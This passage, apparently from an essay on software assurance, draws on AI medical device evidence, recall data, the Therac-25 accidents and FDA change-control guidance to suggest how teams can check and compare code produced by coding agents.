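Clinical evidence can also mean different things. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Ren's much higher count probably includes many studies of accuracy, such as tests of how well a program identifies tumours on stored scans. A device can do well on those without improving anyone's health, much as code can pass its tests without being useful. Abulibdeh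 and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

The recorded causes of recalls provide a check on Henry's point about later changes. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compiled the causes of 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices. Software caused 46% of these recalls, compared with 9% for 510(k) devices overall. Software design alone accounted for 68 of the 162, while changes in software, manufacturing, labelling or suppliers accounted for 11. The original design of AI-enabled devices therefore seems to be a bigger problem than later changes, although manufacturers report the causes themselves and were still investigating 37 of the recalls.

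### The Therac-25

A product can also have a good record because something else prevents its faults from doing harm. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced parts of the machine's software to two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

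The Therac-20 had separate circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical *interlocks*, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion but did not justify the figure.

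AECL's quality assurance manager later said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if it had run all that time without a dangerous failure, the 3/*n* rule would show only that such failures probably occurred less than once in 900 hours.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered "x" for X-ray treatment when the patient needed electrons, then quickly corrected it. One part of the program had already read the X-ray settings and did not register the correction. Another part positioned the equipment for electrons, and nothing checked that the two agreed. The machine stopped with an unexplained error message. It often stopped over minor problems, so the operator resumed the treatment, and the machine fired again. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, may have received 16,500 to 25,000, and died five months later.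 A second patient at the clinic died after the same error occurred in April.

After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same problem on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students used that machine, it blew fuses and shut down. Leveson and Turner report that Borger traced these failures to unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, which triggered the same bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

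The Therac-20's record showed only that the software was safe together with the machine's protective circuits. Comparing its software with the Therac-25's might have revealed no difference in the faulty part, because both had the bug. Similarly, the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX had not changed, but the aircraft had come to depend on them in a more dangerous way.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and that reusing software does not make a new system safe. Hardware backups can also be less independent of the software than they look. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the backups that remain.

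The same thing can happen when an agent reuses code. Suppose a shop's refund program sometimes sends a refund twice, but the bank rejects the duplicate. An agent copies the program into a new service that uses a payment company without this protection. The code is identical and has years of successful use, but some customers now get their money twice. Before reusing the code, the team could check how often the bank had rejected duplicates, since those rejections, like blown fuses, would reveal the fault.

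### Scaling evidence to risk

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends that manufacturers gather more evidence that software works when its failure could do more harm. This nonbinding guidance covers software that manufacturers use to make devices and manage their quality, but not the software in the devices themselves.

A manufacturer first works out what each function of the software is for and how it might fail. It should consider any reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one such as a power cut. If the failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, the function has a *high process risk* and needs stronger evidence. Using a spreadsheet to record production temperatures may need little beyond checking the supplier and setting the program up properly. A custom formula that uses those temperatures to judge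 whether the process is working may need further testing.

Human checks can lower a program's risk rating. In one of the FDA's examples, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. A delivery mistake should not make a device unsafe, because the person checking should reject the wrong materials. If the program also does the checking, the risk is high.

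This is sensible if the person catches the mistakes, but Anthropic's permission study and the 737 MAX crashes are reasons not to assume they will. A manufacturer that hasn't measured how often the checker rejects incorrect materials is using an untested safeguard to justify doing less testing elsewhere.

Software teams can use the same approach to decide how much evidence a change needs. Meta's risk scores estimate how likely a change is to cause serious harm, whereas the FDA starts with what would happen if a function failed. A team needs to consider both, because a simple edit to the program that deletes members' records may be very unlikely to go wrong but still deserves a careful test.

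### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI-enabled devices, who may want to retrain them regularly. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, when it reviews the original device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

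StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan. For a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the program on X-rays from more hospitals, but do not add new parts of the body |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 2,000 X-rays kept out of training, and release it only if it misses no more fractures than the authorised version and raises no more false alarms |
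| Impact assessment | The program may do better on older patients but worse on children, so report results for each group |

The manufacturer can then release updates that meet the plan without a new application. Any other change that would normally need FDA review still needs it, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA also proposed such plans for devices without AI in draft guidance from August 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*.

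The main advantage is that the manufacturer chooses the test before it knows the result, so it can't drop a test that an update failed or quietly widen the range of permitted changes. In the example, comparing every update with the authorised version, not just the previous update, also stops small losses from building up.

A manufacturer could still get a bad update through by trying repeatedly. Suppose an update that is no better than the required standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays for the final test.

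Teams can write similar plans for coding agents. A public library might let an agent update listed software packages without human review if the library's software still calculates the same fines for all of last month's loans. An update to any other package, or one that changed even a single fine, would go to a person. The plan should also limit retries, since an agent can make 20 attempts in an afternoon.

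### Lessons for comparing code

Software comparisons have a large advantage over the 510(k) route because a team can run both versions on the same inputs. A surgeon cannot implant two meshes in the same place in the same patient to see which one fails. The FDA also relies largely on data that the manufacturer supplies, whereas a software team can run the comparison itself, where the agent cannot interfere.

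But the old version of a program can be as poor a standard as a recalled predicate. Before comparing versions, a team should look up the old one's known faults, such as the shop's mistaken discount on gift cards, and check whether the new one still has them.

Combining code from several programs needs particular care, as the hip implant shows. An agent might take a login page from one program and a payment form from another, both used for years without trouble. If the login page keeps people signed in for a month and the payment form relies on the user having just entered a password, a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone could spend the owner's money. Neither original program had this fault, so the team has to test the combination, because comparing each part with its source would not reveal the problem.

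Chains of versions also grow much faster in software. The predicates for the meshes that Zargar and Carr studied had been on sale for an average of about four and a half years, but an agent can produce seven versions of a program in a day. Each is compared with an earlier version that has hardly been used, so the earlier version's faults have had little time to appear.

Suppose the library lets each new version of its catalogue search change the top result for up to 2% of searches. After ten versions, the top result could differ for as many as 20% of searches, even though every version met the limit. Any search on which the first and last versions disagree must be in the difference set of at least one update, so the share of such searches cannot exceed the sum of the shares changed by each update. It can come close to that sum if each update affects different searches.

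A comparison with last month's version would reveal both this and a gradual slowdown. Some of the differences will be improvements the library asked for during the month, so the reviewer has to check all the differences against the searches those changes were meant to affect. If the library asked for better results only on searches for children's books, a different top result for a search on tax law needs an explanation, whichever of the ten versions introduced it.
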